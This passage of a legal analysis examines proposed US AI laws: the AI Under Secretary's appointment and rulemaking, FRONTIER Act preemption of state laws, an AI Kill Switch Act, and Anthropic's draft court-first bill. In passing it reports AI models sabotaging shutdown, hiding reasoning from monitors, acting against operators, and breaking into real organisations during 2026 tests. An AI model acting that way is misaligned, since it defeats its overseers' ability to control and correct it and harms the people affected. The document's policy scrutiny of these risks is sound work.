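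Courts ask whether a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises an officer's work, so the officer's title does not decide whether the Senate must confirm the appointment. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the department's export bureau, did need Senate confirmation. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found a violation because patent judges could cancel patents and no confirmed official could review their decisions. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), it upheld the appointment of a panel whose recommendations decide which preventive care insurers must cover, because the Health Secretary could dismiss the panel's members at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

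The AI Under Secretary would write the rules for safety frameworks and license the verifiers. The bill does not mention dismissal, but courts usually infer that an official who can appoint somebody can also dismiss them. The bill's weak point is review, because it expressly gives the Secretary the final decision on emergency orders, and challengers could argue that this leaves the Under Secretary with the final decision on everything else.

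The most likely plaintiff would be a verifier that had lost its licence. I think it would probably lose, because the power to dismiss the Under Secretary gives the Secretary considerable control. If it won, the court would most likely follow *Arthrex*, keeping the office but giving a confirmed official the power to review its decisions, and send the decision back. A sentence in the bill allowing the Secretary to review and reverse any decision of the Under Secretary would remove the objection, as would requiring Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary.

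The rulemaking power could cause more trouble than the appointment. The Trahan summary calls it "narrow", but it lets the Under Secretary set binding "minimum requirements" for large developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could require every framework to forbid release until a verifier approved the model. That would create an approval licence that Congress never voted for and give private verifiers a veto, which is the power that makes delegation to them most vulnerable in court. A developer would have a strong major questions claim against such a rule. Congress should state that the Under Secretary may not make release depend on anyone's approval.

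### Which state laws would fall

The FRONTIER Act bans state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The ban has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft. The Trahan summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

California could reply that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law took effect in January 2026. But "new" might also mean additional to the federal duties, which would cover SB 53. The sponsors' summary supports that reading, but a judge does not have to follow the summary. Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting "new" or listing the statutes it means to cover.

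A constitutional challenge by the states to the FRONTIER Act would probably fail. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Court also explained that Congress may bar state rules if the effect is to give private companies a right to be free of them. The FRONTIER Act gives developers such a right. States would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection and their own purchases, and their attorneys general could enforce many of the federal duties.

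### The AI Kill Switch Act and incidents that have already happened

The text of Lieu's bill before the U.S. House of Representatives allows a shutdown order after any of four incidents: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring system, or loss of control.

Only one of the four requires any harm. Loss of control includes a model behaving contrary to its operator's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which might cover a bank's customer-service agent issuing an unauthorised refund. The Secretary's response must be "proportionate", so a worldwide shutdown over the refund would not survive review. But the bill sets no burden of proof or expiry date, and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons.

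The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not decide within five days, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force throughout. The company can challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, with a shorter wait than under the FRONTIER Act. But a court of appeals is poorly equipped to find out what a model did, and would need a record that the Secretary has no clear duty to compile.

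The strongest ground for challenging a shutdown is that it can last indefinitely. A court would probably uphold one in the first weeks after a real disaster, when officials are reacting to what a system did and no one's speech is at issue. It would grow more sceptical as months passed without a hearing, or if the only incident was a model that hid its reasoning from a monitor. The bill needs an expiry date, and written findings and a hearing before any extension. The Secretary could also impose penalties of up to $20 million a day in-house, and the bill should require the department to sue for them instead.

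The bill could also defeat its own purpose by excluding incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming must happen in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, so the companies could argue that the Secretary had no power over the incidents that most resemble a loss of control. It would be better to exclude only tests that harm nobody outside the laboratory.

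The revenue test has a similar flaw. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model is exempt at least until the January after its launch, and perhaps until it has been on sale for a full calendar year. On that reading, Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt when the government took it offline three days after its release. The Secretary must update the definitions by rule every year and may consider any "relevant" factor, so the Secretary could correct this but could also extend the bill to much smaller companies. Congress should count revenue from all of a company's covered models and limit how far the Secretary may change the numbers.

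### Making the government go to court first

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

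This design satisfies *Freedman* almost completely, because the government carries the burden and the developer can speak freely until a judge has ruled. A developer would be left to dispute the facts of its own case. The design would also have prevented the June export order, unless officials could have cited another statute. It is the proposal most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, partly because it gives officials so little power.

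Hashim reports the main objections. Evaluators would certify themselves, developers could choose the cheapest and least demanding evaluator, and the department could never set standards for evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft leaves out the harm of keeping the model available. Judges deciding on injunctions usually weigh both harms.

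Going to court first can be quick. In 1971 the government got a temporary order against *The New York Times* on the day it sued, and federal judges can issue such orders without hearing the other side. Congress could keep the draft's structure and let a judge suspend a model for 14 days on preliminary evidence while both sides prepared. It could also tell the judge to weigh the danger of doing nothing. These changes would answer the most serious safety objection while keeping most of the constitutional protection. They would not help with published weights, which others could copy before a judge could act.

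The draft is more aggressive towards the states. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued that federal preemption should be "surgical". Yet the draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so a state judge could lose that power even if Commerce never went to court. The states' best response is political, because Congress can preempt state remedies as well as state rules. Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite it.

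### A waiting period and a full licence

Amodei's proposed waiting period is easier to defend than his proposed power to block training. A laboratory would have to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. This rule applies regardless of the model's output and mainly restrains what happens inside a company, so a court would probably see it as regulation of conduct. The laboratory's best argument would be that "much stronger" is too vague to obey, so Congress would need a published measure of strength and a wait that ends automatically. The power to block "risky" training would need a definition of the danger and quick access to a judge. Otherwise a researcher could argue that an official was deciding which experiments could take place.

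A full approval licence faces the hardest legal test because the applicant must prove safety and the government can withhold approval by doing nothing. A model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy would create a new federal agency with risk tiers, hardware monitoring and emergency powers, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. Separate chapters for hardware, security and release would make it easier for a judge to strike down one part and keep the others, which Judge Fletcher could not do with the encryption rules.

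The strongest claim against such a licence would be prior restraint, especially if a university team that wanted to publish weights for study brought it. A court would probably strike down or suspend refusals based on a model's answers, even if it upheld the rest of the scheme. To save those refusals, Congress would have to list the forbidden abilities, treat a missed agency deadline as approval, and require the agency to defend each refusal in court within a fortnight. The agency would then have to finish testing a model before refusing a licence.
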